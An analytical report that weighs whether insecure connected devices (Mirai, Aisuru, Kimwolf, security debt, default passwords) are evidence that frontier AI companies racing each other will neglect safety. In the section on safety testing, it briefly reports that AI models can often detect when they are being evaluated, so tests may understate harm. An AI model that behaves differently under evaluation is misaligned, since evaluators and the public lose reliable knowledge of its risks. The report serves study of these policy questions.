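# Connected-device security as evidence about AI races

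## The argument from connected devices to AI

Companies that made internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders sold products that strangers could easily take over, and the damage spread well beyond the buyers' homes. Some officials, engineers and commentators treat such history as a warning about artificial intelligence. They argue by analogy that competition will lead companies hurrying to build the most capable AI models to neglect safety, just as device makers hurrying to market neglected security.

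### Connected devices

A connected device, also called an Internet of Things (IoT) device, is a consumer or small-office product with its own software and an internet connection. *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) quotes a narrower definition that the US standards body NIST proposed in a 2019 draft. Under that definition, the device has at least one sensor or actuator (a part that measures the physical world or acts on it) and at least one network interface, and it is not a conventional computer. A home router fits this definition poorly because it doesn't measure or move anything. This report still includes routers because companies make them, and attackers hijack them, in much the same way as other connected devices.

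Low margins shape the connected-device trade. *Security and the Internet of Things*, a 2017 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, contrasts it with the market for computers and phones, where Microsoft, Apple and Google earn enough from their software to employ large teams that test it before release and fix it afterwards. Recorders and home routers sell at a much lower margin and are often built by offshore third parties, and Schneier wrote that the companies involved lack the expertise to make them secure. In *When Your Thing Won't Behave*, Brennecke, Fridgen and colleagues (2024) describe hardware and software platforms shared by different device models, and warn that this sharing can aggravate security risks. A flaw in a shared component appears in every product that contains it, even across brands.

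Firmware is the software built into a device, and usually only the maker can update it. Schneier reported that most of these devices could not be patched at all. Some routers could be, but only an expert would attempt the procedure. The only way to fix an insecure video recorder was to throw it away and buy a new one.

A default password is set at the factory, and it is universal if every unit of a model shares it. Anyone who finds a universal password in a manual can log in to every reachable unit whose owner hasn't changed it. Some makers wrote the login into the firmware, where the owner could not change it. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) lists such hardcoded credentials and unpatchable firmware among the shortcuts that grew into "Internet-scale liabilities".

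An attacker can automate the break-in with a program that scans internet addresses, tries a short list of factory logins on each device that responds, and installs its own code wherever a login works. The hijacked devices form a botnet, which the attacker controls as a group. One common use is a flooding attack, or distributed denial of service (DDoS), which overwhelms a target with traffic from many machines at once. On 21 October 2016, attackers used the Mirai botnet to flood Dyn, a company whose service many large websites depended on, and Twitter and Reddit went offline.

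Schneier attributes the market's failure to correct itself to what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The owner of a hijacked camera may notice nothing. The buyer had a cheap device that still worked and did not know any of the victims, and the seller had moved on to newer models.

### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. Its examples from March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the US company Anthropic and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models now have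 successors, but they still illustrate a difference in how companies release their models.

Claude is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers that the provider controls and users reach it over the internet. Anthropic can therefore change, restrict or withdraw it for all users at once. R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

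In that one respect, a downloaded model resembles a camera that has already been sold. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a 2024 UK government consultation, advised companies to take particular care with open-source models, a category that overlaps with open-weight ones, because responsibility for maintaining and securing them "becomes complex".

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

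1. Makers of connected devices neglected security.
2. Competition to ship early caused that neglect.
3. The same cause acts on the developers of frontier AI.
4. Frontier AI developers will therefore neglect safety too.
5. What repaired the device market will also repair AI.

Few people dispute premise 1. *Reflecting on Recurring Failures in IoT Development* (2022), a study of device failures reported in the news, traced half of them to cybersecurity problems. Journalists pick dramatic failures, so that share can't be generalized to the whole market. The repetition of old mistakes is better evidence. In critical infrastructure, insecure remote access let people in without a login, a concern the US National Research Council had raised in 2007. A maker who leaves a security flaw open years after engineers described it is neglecting it, whatever the reason.

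Premise 2 concerns why connected devices are insecure, and most of the argument depends on it. A race here means competition that rewards being earlier than rivals. Schneier's explanation does not require a race, because if buyers ignore security and the harm falls on strangers, a company with no rivals has just as little reason to pay for it. Microsoft, Apple and Google do have rivals, and Schneier thinks they compete partly on security. Morabito and Tatipamula instead point to timing, since connected devices arrived before low-power AI chips existed and while edge computing (processing data on or near the device) was in its infancy. Timing explains well why sensors could detect a fire but do nothing about it, but it explains shared factory passwords poorly, since better chips would not have prevented them.

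An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, states premise 3 almost word for word. The respondent wrote that incentives push all developers to rush, to be first to capture the profits, and to underinvest in safety, because the profits are private and society bears the harm. This is one person's opinion, not a finding of the study. The respondent also describes two pressures, the rush to be first and the externality, and only the rush matches the cause named in premise 2.

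Premise 4 is a conclusion from the three before it, and it follows only if nothing in the AI industry offsets the pressure. Bommasani and colleagues look to the early internet, tobacco and oil for lessons about AI, but they do not reach this conclusion. They write that no two cases of technological change are ever entirely parallel, and they do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives as oil and tobacco firms. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they name thresholds of danger and promise to act if a model crosses one. According to the report, time will tell whether the companies keep these promises. The report also notes that developers can test a frontier model in isolation and keep more control over its release than the builders of the internet had.

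On premise 5, someone could accept that AI companies will neglect safety and still doubt that rules written for cameras would help. The premise also assumes that the device market's problems have now been fixed. Britain has required device makers to meet baseline security standards since 29 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Secure by design* page. But Palmer (2026), in *Hacked Fridges and the Messy History Smart Device Cybersecurity*, written in November 2026 after attacks on supermarket fridges and freezers, judged that progress over a decade had been slow.

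### Who draws the comparison

Two senior security officials made a version of this comparison in 2023, though neither was talking about connected devices in particular. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Lindy Cameron (2023), then head of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likened the rise of AI to the internet boom of the 1990s, when people expected the internet to be benign and gave little thought to securing it. She said security is often "a secondary consideration when the pace of development is high". She wanted AI developers to anticipate attacks from the outset because they could not count on adding defences later.

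Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), came closer to premise 2. She told a conference that year that the technology industry had allowed "speed to market and features" to put safety and security "in the backseat", according to the trade publication CIO Dive. She warned against making some of the same mistakes with AI. She was criticizing technology companies in general, which include the large software firms that Schneier had presented as the better example.

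British officials have since built a link between devices and AI into policy, which puts premise 5 into practice, though only for security. In the *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), ministers confirmed a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI and described the work as closely linked to their initiatives on consumer devices. They planned to start with the voluntary code and turn it into a global standard, and 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question supported this plan. Both codes are now part of one scheme. According to the UK government's *Cyber security codes of practice* page, a technology provider is expected to follow the AI code if its product includes AI and the device code if it makes consumer devices.

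In 2026, the discussion turned to AI that writes software. Richard Horne, Cameron's successor at the NCSC, spoke at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 24 March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* report. The Record reported that he called software written by hand "consistently vulnerable" and saw AI coding tools as a chance to do better, provided that their makers design and train them from the outset not to spread new flaws. He drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history than Cameron or Easterly did.

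People who do mention connected devices tend to worry about something other than frontier developers. Jim Carroll, a futurist who lectures to executives, called smart devices a bad implementation of a great idea and predicted the same for companies rushing to adopt AI, which are the AI industry's customers. A commentator in IT Brief UK compared the rapid spread of cameras and thermostats to the rush to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In *We Knew It Was Coming*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Martens (2026) blamed a market that rewards speed and penalises security. This is close to premise 2, but Martens used the 1990s internet as the precedent. Security vendors also have a commercial interest in raising the alarm.

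Morabito and Tatipamula give the fullest scholarly treatment. They call the Internet of Things a warning, not a template, for AI in robots, drones and medical machines. The AI models in these machines change within weeks, while the hardware stays in service for years. The two become mismatched and security lapses, much as it did when manufacturers stopped supporting earlier connected devices that were still in use. Morabito and Tatipamula focus on design and maintenance and say almost nothing about rivalry between companies.

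No published study appears to compare the device industry directly with frontier AI companies and ask whether competition lowered safety in both. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a wider gap, saying that researchers have built formal models of AI races but that structural comparison with other coordination failures is "less developed". None of these officials or writers asserts all five premises, so the complete argument combines claims that different people have made about different technologies.

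### Three claims about AI

In November 2023 Easterly told Reuters that technology products ship "full of vulnerabilities" and that AI was "moving too fast", as Ljunggren reported in *AI threat demands new approach to security designs* (2023). Ljunggren also reported that leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The article contains three complaints about AI that a reader could mistake for one: that AI products have ordinary security holes, that AI companies do too little safety testing, and that AI development as a whole goes too fast.

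The claim about security holes has the closest parallel in the device record. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 publicly disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, up 34.6% from 2024. Nearly half of those with a severity score were rated high or critical. The count also rises when there are more AI products and more people inspecting them, so it does not show that the average product got worse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a better idea of the cause. Each of the four open-source agents it examined had only some of the available protections, just as the camera makers had left out known defences. Many of the remaining weaknesses match problems that operating system designers have dealt with before. Combining the protections already present across the four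 agents would improve security without new research.

Safety testing is different from security. A company tries to find out before release what its model might do, or might help a user do, even without a security breach. Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's assessment from April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also report that models can often detect an evaluation, so tests may understate the harm a model would do in use. Testers of video recorders have not faced this problem. The UK consultation kept the two subjects apart and confined its AI code to security. Insecure cameras are therefore only indirect evidence about AI safety testing, because the inference assumes that whatever led companies to skip security will also lead them to skip safety testing.

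The complaint about pace could be true even if every company secured and tested its products carefully, because regulators, defenders and the public also need time to adapt. Anne Keast-Butler, head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in 2026 that much of the danger comes from the speed of AI development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*. Schneier had a similar worry about devices and urged people to think twice about what they connect. There is some precedent for slowing down. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how computer security specialists, after seeing hastily built designs fail, began to spend far longer on defining requirements and testing, and came to distrust systems that had skipped those steps. But these were experts judging one another's work, and buyers of cheap cameras had no such way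 to tell a careful product from a careless one.

The strongest support for the argument would be evidence that device makers under more pressure to ship early produced less secure products than otherwise similar makers, and that frontier AI companies cut safety work when a rival draws close. The argument would weaken most if device makers with little competition turned out to be just as careless, or if frontier AI companies turned out to keep up their safety work under heavy competition because failures do them too much harm.

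## What security debt is and how connected devices build it up

It is hard to measure whether device makers neglected security without specifying what they left undone. Security debt is engineers' term for security work that a maker leaves undone at release. The consequences come later and grow with the number of units in use. A universal password saves a little money at the factory, but once a million cameras with that password are in people's homes, changing the production line doesn't fix them.

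### Where the term comes from

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, when he wrote, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they don't, the interest is the time they lose working with poor code. Engineers now call this technical debt.

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode, applied the idea to security. Wysopal (2011), in *Application Security Debt and Application Interest Rates*, announced two blog posts that modelled the vulnerabilities in a program as a debt. Geer and Wysopal (2013), in *Security Debt*, explained that this debt is worse than the ordinary kind because people run into bugs by accident, while attackers go looking for vulnerabilities. They compared it to a loan that someone hostile has bought and can call in at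 the worst possible moment.

Wysopal had measured the debt as the expected loss from break-ins. *Fixes to Wysopal's Application Security Debt Metric*, a reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, separated two costs that this measure combined. The principal is what it costs to fix the product, and the interest is what break-ins cost until it is fixed. The principal is easier to estimate. Suppose a program cost $1 million to write. There is a 5% chance that its managers will fix nothing, an 80% chance of minor fixes costing 10% of the original budget, and a 15% chance of a substantial rewrite costing 50%. The expected principal is 0.80 × $100,000 + 0.15 × $500,000 = $155,000. The interest depends on what attackers do, and the post describes it as very hard to estimate.

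Each connected device sold gives attackers another machine to hijack, so the interest on the security debt rises with sales. The principal stays fairly flat if the maker can write one patch and send it to every unit over the internet. If not, the maker has to replace the hardware to repay the debt, and the principal rises with sales too.

Wysopal's model also assumed that one organisation writes the program, uses it and suffers the break-ins. When a camera maker takes on security debt, the interest falls on its customers and on strangers, who suffer the losses from break-ins. Geer and Wysopal noticed a similar shift in software licences, which disclaim all responsibility for faults. A supplier that can disclaim responsibility behaves as if its interest rate were close to zero.

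### What counts as security debt

Technical debt and security debt overlap, but a product can have either one alone. Firmware that is badly organised but hard to break into has only technical debt, while tidy, well-documented firmware with the same password on every device has only security debt. Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021), in *Security Debt*, reviewed 22 publications and found that the two differ in their interest. The interest on technical debt is extra maintenance work, whereas on security debt it is extra risk, which leads to losses mostly when someone exploits the weakness.

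A vulnerability is a single flaw, and it doesn't always create lasting security debt. If a maker learns of a flaw on Monday and patches every unit by Friday, very little debt remains. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), a study of the software company Red Hat, calls vulnerabilities a typical indicator of security debt but not the only one. Counting them can also mislead. By Wysopal's figures, a program with five flaws of one common type had an expected loss of about $19 million, while a program with one flaw of that type and four of another, also five in total, had an expected loss of about $5 million. The Shostack blog's author doubted that the gap was real, because a determined attacker needs only one way in.

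Debt is harder to separate from age. Suppose a router's maker used good encryption and fixed flaws as they were found, for as long as people normally keep a router. If someone still runs it twenty years later and the encryption no longer holds, the router has aged, but its maker left nothing undone at release. Suppose another maker plans three years of updates for a router that people usually keep for eight. The five-year gap, which the maker could see when it set the price, is security debt even if the firmware had no flaws when the router went on sale.

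Other definitions are broader or narrower. *Security Debt*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, includes the risk from outdated systems of every kind. That suits an organisation deciding what to replace, since an attacker doesn't care why a system is weak, but it is too broad for judging whether a maker was careless. Veracode now defines security debt much more narrowly, as known vulnerabilities that have gone unresolved for more than a year. Its *2026 State of Software Security* reports that 82% of organisations have some. This definition makes counting possible, but it leaves out a camera's universal password during the camera's first year on sale, along with every flaw that nobody has reported yet.

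These definitions cover security work left undone for any reason. Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025), in *Security Debt in Practice*, distinguish willful security debt, which developers accept to deliver sooner, from unintentional debt, which comes from not knowing better. In the research they reviewed, the most commonly cited cause was lack of security awareness, and time pressure was one of several others. Of the 22 software practitioners they interviewed, some put speed of delivery ahead of security and others consistently did not. Security debt in a product therefore doesn't prove that its maker was in a hurry.

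### Universal default passwords

A universal password is the simplest security debt to avoid, because the maker can give each unit its own login or make the buyer choose one during setup. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen et al., 2019) is the largest measurement of device security in homes. It used data from the antivirus company Avast, whose software lets customers scan their home networks. The data covered 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes, from scans that users started themselves in December 2018, more than two years after the Mirai attacks. On each device with a service it could test, the scanner tried about 200 logins, including known factory defaults and other common passwords.

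Two old services, FTP for transferring files and Telnet for typing commands remotely, gave the clearest results. Fewer than one connected device in ten offered either. Among the devices that offered FTP, the share with a guessable login ranged from just under 15% in Western Europe to more than 55% in Sub-Saharan Africa. The username "admin" with the password "admin" accounted for 88% of the weak FTP logins and worked on devices from 571 vendors. Weak logins were therefore a habit shared across the industry, since so many companies are unlikely to have all copied one careless competitor.

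Routers from TP-Link, the most common brand in the sample, did worse. Kumar and colleagues found guessable passwords on the administration pages of 1.2 million of them, about 30% of the 3.8 million TP-Link routers in the data and nearly half of the 2.5 million the scanner could test. Almost all the guessable logins used "admin" as both username and password. But the rate varied by region, from under 17% of TP-Link routers in North America to nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The maker was the same, so something else also mattered, perhaps the models on sale, the internet providers that set them up, or the owners. The study could not separate these possible causes.

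Remote attackers could not reach most of these weak logins, because the devices sat behind routers that exposed nothing to the internet. Only about 3% of homes were visible from outside. More than half of those had a known vulnerability or a weak password. If the proportions held across the whole sample, that would be over 230,000 homes, which is enough to provide plenty of machines for a botnet.

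The sample probably makes homes look safer than they were, because Avast's software warned its users about the problems it found, and some had already changed a password or returned a device. The figures are also eight years old and describe the market before Britain and others banned universal passwords. They are good evidence of how common the habit was but don't reliably show what shops sell now.

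### Firmware that nobody patches

A firmware flaw stays open if the device has no channel for receiving updates, if the maker never writes a patch, or if the owner never installs the patch. An attacker sees the same open flaw in each case, but the responsibility differs. The maker alone decides whether to build an update channel and write a patch. An owner who ignores a patch is partly responsible, but less so if only an expert would try to install it, as with the routers Schneier described.

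Large software companies can keep their security debt under control because they can update software already in use. Geer and Wysopal gave the example of Google, which in 2013 appeared to be releasing new versions of Chrome every three to five days, often enough that attackers struggled to keep up. Microsoft cleared an older debt by rewriting its web server software from scratch, after which reports of new vulnerabilities fell sharply. Neither method helps a company that can't update the devices it has sold. Geer and Wysopal described such products as "an installed base too big to overwrite" and compared them to banks that are too big to fail.

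Attackers keep using old flaws for many years. In August 2026 Fortinet, a company that sells network security products, reported on a new botnet that it named Evooo1Bot. The Japanese version of its report, ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), lists ten flaws that the botnet's operators were trying to exploit. Each flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, includes a year. The oldest is from 2007, the newest two are from 2025, and seven of the ten are from 2022 or earlier.

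The 2007 flaw is in an Alcatel telephone system for businesses. Another, from 2019, is in industrial control equipment. The oldest flaw in a home router on the list dates from 2016 and affects several Netgear models, so ten years is a fairer figure than nineteen for consumer devices. Most of the other flaws are in routers too, from Tenda, D-Link and Telesquare.

Evooo1Bot reuses the flooding code from Mirai, whose source is public, and adds a function that relays other people's traffic through the hijacked device. It also carries a list of more than 150 logins for SSH, a newer way to control a machine remotely. The bot can take over even a fully patched device if the owner has left a guessable password in place.

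Fortinet saw attempts to break in, which may not have succeeded. The Record's *New Mirai variant adds stealth capabilities to notorious botnet code* noted that Fortinet did not say how many devices were hijacked. Trying an old flaw takes an attacker almost no effort, so it may be on the list only because the operators were being thorough. But they labeled the attempts on each flaw separately, and Fortinet's researchers think they were tracking which ones worked. If so, they would have little reason to keep using an attack that never succeeded.

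The list of flaws doesn't show how many of the devices had no patch and how many had owners who never installed one. When Fortinet described another piece of malware that October, it blamed several causes, only some of which are the makers' responsibility. ASCII.jp's *感染したシステムをリモート制御可能なプロキシノードに変えるマルウェア「ClingSTUN」* (2026) reports that Fortinet's researchers named late patching, firmware past the end of its support, and services that owners had needlessly exposed to the internet.

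### Devices that outlive their support

A support period is the time during which a maker promises security updates. When people keep a device for longer than that, a stock of unsupported units builds up. If sales are steady, its size is

Unsupported stock = yearly sales × (years in use − years supported)

As an illustration, suppose a maker sells 1 million routers a year, people use each one for 8 years, and the maker supports it for 3. Then 8 million routers are in use at any time, and 1 million × (8 − 3) = 5 million of them get no updates. Extending support to 5 years would cut the number without updates to 3 million. If the hardware lasted 10 years and support stayed at 3, that number would rise to 7 million, so more durable hardware adds to the security debt even though it saves buyers money.

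The same arithmetic shows that if the government required 8 years of support only for routers sold from now on, the rule would take effect slowly.

| Years since the rule began | Units in use that predate the rule | Units in use without support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 6 million | 5 million |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 5 | 3 million | 3 million |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

After two years, six of the eight yearly cohorts still predate the rule. The number of unsupported routers has not fallen, because each year people throw away a million old ones while another million reach the end of their three years of support. It starts to fall only after the third year. A ban on universal passwords would work a little faster, because the number of routers with those passwords would fall as soon as people began replacing old ones. Either way, attackers would still have millions of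 old routers to target for years after the law passed.

In real markets, sales grow or shrink, some owners keep a device for fifteen years, and some makers count support from the model's release date, so a router that sits in a warehouse for a year loses a year of updates before anyone buys it. An unsupported device is also not necessarily open to attack, because it may have no exploitable flaw.

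Some devices do last that long. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese service that checks people's home devices for security problems. The researchers identified the model of the risky device for 283 users, and 42 of those devices were past the end of support: 23 network storage devices from QNAP, 14 routers from NEC and 5 web cameras from Panasonic, with sale dates from 2007 to 2016. People who use such a service are probably more careful than average, so we can't infer a device's typical life from these cases, but they do make eight years look like a modest assumption. Many users dealt with an unsupported device after the service told them about it, while far fewer dealt with an open Telnet service. This suggests that at least some owners had kept old equipment because nobody had warned them.

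Few buyers could work out the gap, because few makers publish how long they will support a product. In September and October 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, looked for this information for 184 products in 64 categories, from routers and baby monitors to hearing aids and washing machines. They chose the products mostly from lists of top-rated models, and for each one they spent up to three minutes on the maker's product page and up to three minutes on a Google search. According to the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), 163 of the product pages, or 88.6%, gave no support period or end date. The Google search failed for 124 products. For 120 products, nearly two thirds, neither the page nor the search gave an answer.

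Some of the answers were wrong or contradictory. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support. Elsewhere on the maker's site, one of those devices had an end date in 2028, and the other had received its last security update in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period. The FTC staff also cited a Consumer Reports study which found that only three of 21 major appliance brands told customers how long they guaranteed updates.

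These studies measured disclosure, and a company may support a product for ten years without advertising it. Three minutes is also a short search, though the staff chose it to match what a shopper might do. For 30 products, the maker had published the information on its own website but left it off the product page. Cost can't easily explain the omission, since adding a line to a web page is almost free. Makers have an obvious reason to keep quiet if their support period is short or if they haven't decided on one yet.

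### No known flaw and no updates

A definition of security debt has to account for devices that have no known flaws but cannot be updated. An example is a small internet camera with a different password on every unit and firmware that nobody can change after it leaves the factory. By Veracode's definition, the camera carries no debt because it has no known vulnerability to resolve. Wysopal's original posts based the debt on latent vulnerabilities, which exist whether or not anyone has noticed them, so by that definition nobody knows whether the camera carries debt.

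If security debt is security work left undone at release, the camera has it from the day it goes on sale, because the maker skipped the update channel. This is true even though nobody has ever broken into the camera. The definition of technical debt that Martinez and colleagues quote covers a "contingent liability", an obligation that arises only if some later event happens. Here the later event is the discovery of a flaw, and without an update channel the maker has no way to send a fix.

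A device with no catalogued flaws may also be open to attack. In October 2024 the internet company Akamai noticed attackers trying to exploit an uncatalogued flaw in devices made by Edimax. Its researchers then found that code demonstrating the attack had existed since June 2023. The flaw did not get its catalogue number, CVE-2025-1316, until 2025, so for well over a year an owner who looked up the device in the catalogue would have found no sign of it.

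The strict reading needs one exception. An update channel is itself software that attackers can abuse, and Geer and Wysopal warn that adding software gives them more to attack. The maker of a very simple device, such as a light switch that connects only to a hub in the same house, might do the security work and reasonably decide that the device is safer with firmware nobody can change. A camera that faces the internet for eight years runs far more code and is exposed to far more potential attackers, and its maker could not honestly expect to have got everything right the first time.

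## Who bears the harm: Mirai and later botnets

When hijacked cameras knock a website offline, the damage is an externality, because the website's owner neither made nor bought the cameras. The usual example of an externality is factory smoke, which the neighbours breathe whether or not they buy the factory's products.

An externality can make neglect profitable even when prevention is cheap. Suppose a maker sells 1 million cameras with a universal password, and giving each camera its own password would cost 20 cents, or $200,000 in all. Attackers will use the cameras to do $5 million of damage to websites and $50,000 of damage to the cameras' owners. Separate passwords would prevent all $5.05 million of this damage. But even buyers who knew this would pay at most $50,000 extra in total to avoid their own losses, so the maker would lose at least $150,000 by adding the passwords. It would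 lose this money even if it had no rivals and no deadline.

### How Mirai spread

Mirai has been measured unusually well. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructs its first seven months. Each infected device probed random internet addresses for other devices that offered Telnet. When one answered, the infected device tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory logins for particular cameras, recorders and routers. If a login worked, the infected device sent the address and login to the attackers' server, and a separate program then logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device shut down any rival malware, started probing for more victims and waited for commands. Restarting a device removed the infection but didn't change the factory password that had let the attackers in.

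The researchers could count Mirai's probes because of a quirk in its code. Every request to open a connection carries a sequence number, which is normally random, but in Mirai's probes it equalled the address being probed. Merit Network, a US network operator, ran a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million addresses monitored for unsolicited traffic. Over the study period, the telescope received 116.2 billion packets whose sequence number matched their destination address, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

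Those probes came from 55.4 million addresses but far fewer devices, because internet providers reassign addresses and one camera can appear under many of them. The researchers instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, at first doubling roughly every 75 minutes. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked briefly near 600,000 at the end of November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

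Mirai needed only the 62 guessable logins to infect its first few hundred thousand devices and launch the attacks that made it famous. The November peak came from a new version that, on 26 November, began exploiting a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely.

### The victims

One early target was Krebs on Security, journalist Brian Krebs's website. The attack of 21 September 2016 reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. Akamai, which was protecting the site, recorded a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses, and 96.4% of them matched devices that the telescope had detected sending Mirai probes. Attacks on OVH, a French hosting company, had begun three days earlier. On 30 September someone published Mirai's source code, and rival groups soon ran their own botnets.

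Antonakakis and colleagues think the flood that hit Dyn on 21 October was probably aimed at gaming networks. They found that the same botnet attacked PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services that day, and that the Dyn machines it hit handled PlayStation's domain names. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter went down because they used Dyn too. About 71% of the attacking addresses matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may also have taken part.

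Akamai also ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the commands it received. It logged 64,000 attack commands between 27 September 2016 and the end of February 2017. Merging repeated commands left 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. The logging began too late to include the attacks on Krebs and OVH. Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, was attacked most often, 616 times. Game servers were frequent targets, and a Russian cooking blog was attacked 157 times.

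The harm also crossed borders. On the day of the Krebs attack, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while about half of the targets logged later were in the United States. A Colombian regulator that forced owners to clean up their recorders would have spent Colombian money mostly to benefit foreigners.

### The makers

To find out who made the infected devices, the researchers used banners, the short texts a device sends to a computer that connects to it. They could identify the device type or maker from only 31.5% of the 1.8 million banners they collected. The most informative banners came from devices that offered secure web pages. In that group, the Chinese camera maker Dahua accounted for 36.4% of banners and MultiTech for 26.8%, together more than 60%. D-Link accounted for 37.9% of the banners from devices that offered FTP, though more than half of that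 group remained unidentified. These shares are rough because some devices appear in the data more than once.

Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. Kumar and colleagues later found that weak logins were common across the industry. But a weak password gives an attacker tens of thousands of machines only if a large company uses it. A few companies could therefore have made Mirai much smaller by changing how they set up their products.

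The makers faced mixed consequences. Within days of the Dyn attack, Hangzhou Xiongmai, a Chinese supplier of parts for cameras and recorders, announced a recall of some webcams sold in the United States. Netgear began paying people who reported flaws in its router software in January 2017. That month the FTC sued D-Link over the security of its routers and cameras, and in the 2019 settlement D-Link agreed to run a software security programme. In 2018 the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Dahua, Huawei and ZTE because of concerns about Chinese state spying, not botnets. None of these measures required a maker to compensate Mirai's victims. Ten years after Mirai, flaws in D-Link routers were still among those the Evooo1Bot operators were trying to exploit.

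### Aisuru and Kimwolf

In 2016, a home router that blocked incoming connections protected most of the devices behind it from attackers, but by late 2025 this protection was failing.

The botnet Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In October 2025 its operators used it to start a variant called Kimwolf, which could infect devices behind the router. Kimwolf got in through residential proxy services, which rent out households' internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a home. Some cheap Android TV boxes come with the proxy software already installed. A flaw in many of the services let Kimwolf's operators go through a box into the home network and infect other devices there. Kimwolf spread to more than 2 million devices, and researchers found it in company and government networks as well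 as homes.

Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy providers, made the flaw public on 2 January 2026. Dozens of providers then fixed their networks, and Kimwolf broke up into smaller botnets that were easier to deal with. But other attackers copied how it spread and competed with it for the same devices.

Estimates of these botnets vary widely. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) put Aisuru at 1 to 4 million devices, while the network operator Arelion put it at more than 500,000 (Tarre, 2026, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*). Each company sees mainly the attacks that reach its own network. The largest that Arelion saw was 6.1 terabits per second, while Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives a record of 31.4, about fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because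 it sells protection against flooding attacks and uses its reports to promote it. But the US government, which sells no such protection, also put the largest attacks at about 30 terabits per second.

### The March 2026 operation

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized internet domains and servers that controlled the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) put the number of hijacked devices at over 3 million, mostly devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Prosecutors attributed more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. The operators rented the devices out to other criminals, and some attackers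 demanded money from their victims.

Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf. By then, US prosecutors had said that some of its victims had each lost more than $1 million (Krebs on Security, 2026).

Seizing the control servers cuts attackers off from the devices they hijacked but doesn't repair those devices, so another group can hijack them again. Cloudflare's counts for the following months don't show a clear success or failure. The totals in the last column come from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). They include attacks of any size that flood a network connection, but not those that overload a website with page requests.

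| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second | All network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 130 | 10.0 million |
| April to June | 805 | 13.2 million |
| July to September | 251 | 18.2 million |

In its report on the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the fall in very large attacks from 805 to 251 might reflect the March operation. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because the police acted at the end of the first quarter and the number of attacks then rose sixfold before it fell. Even after the fall, it was nearly twice the first-quarter figure.

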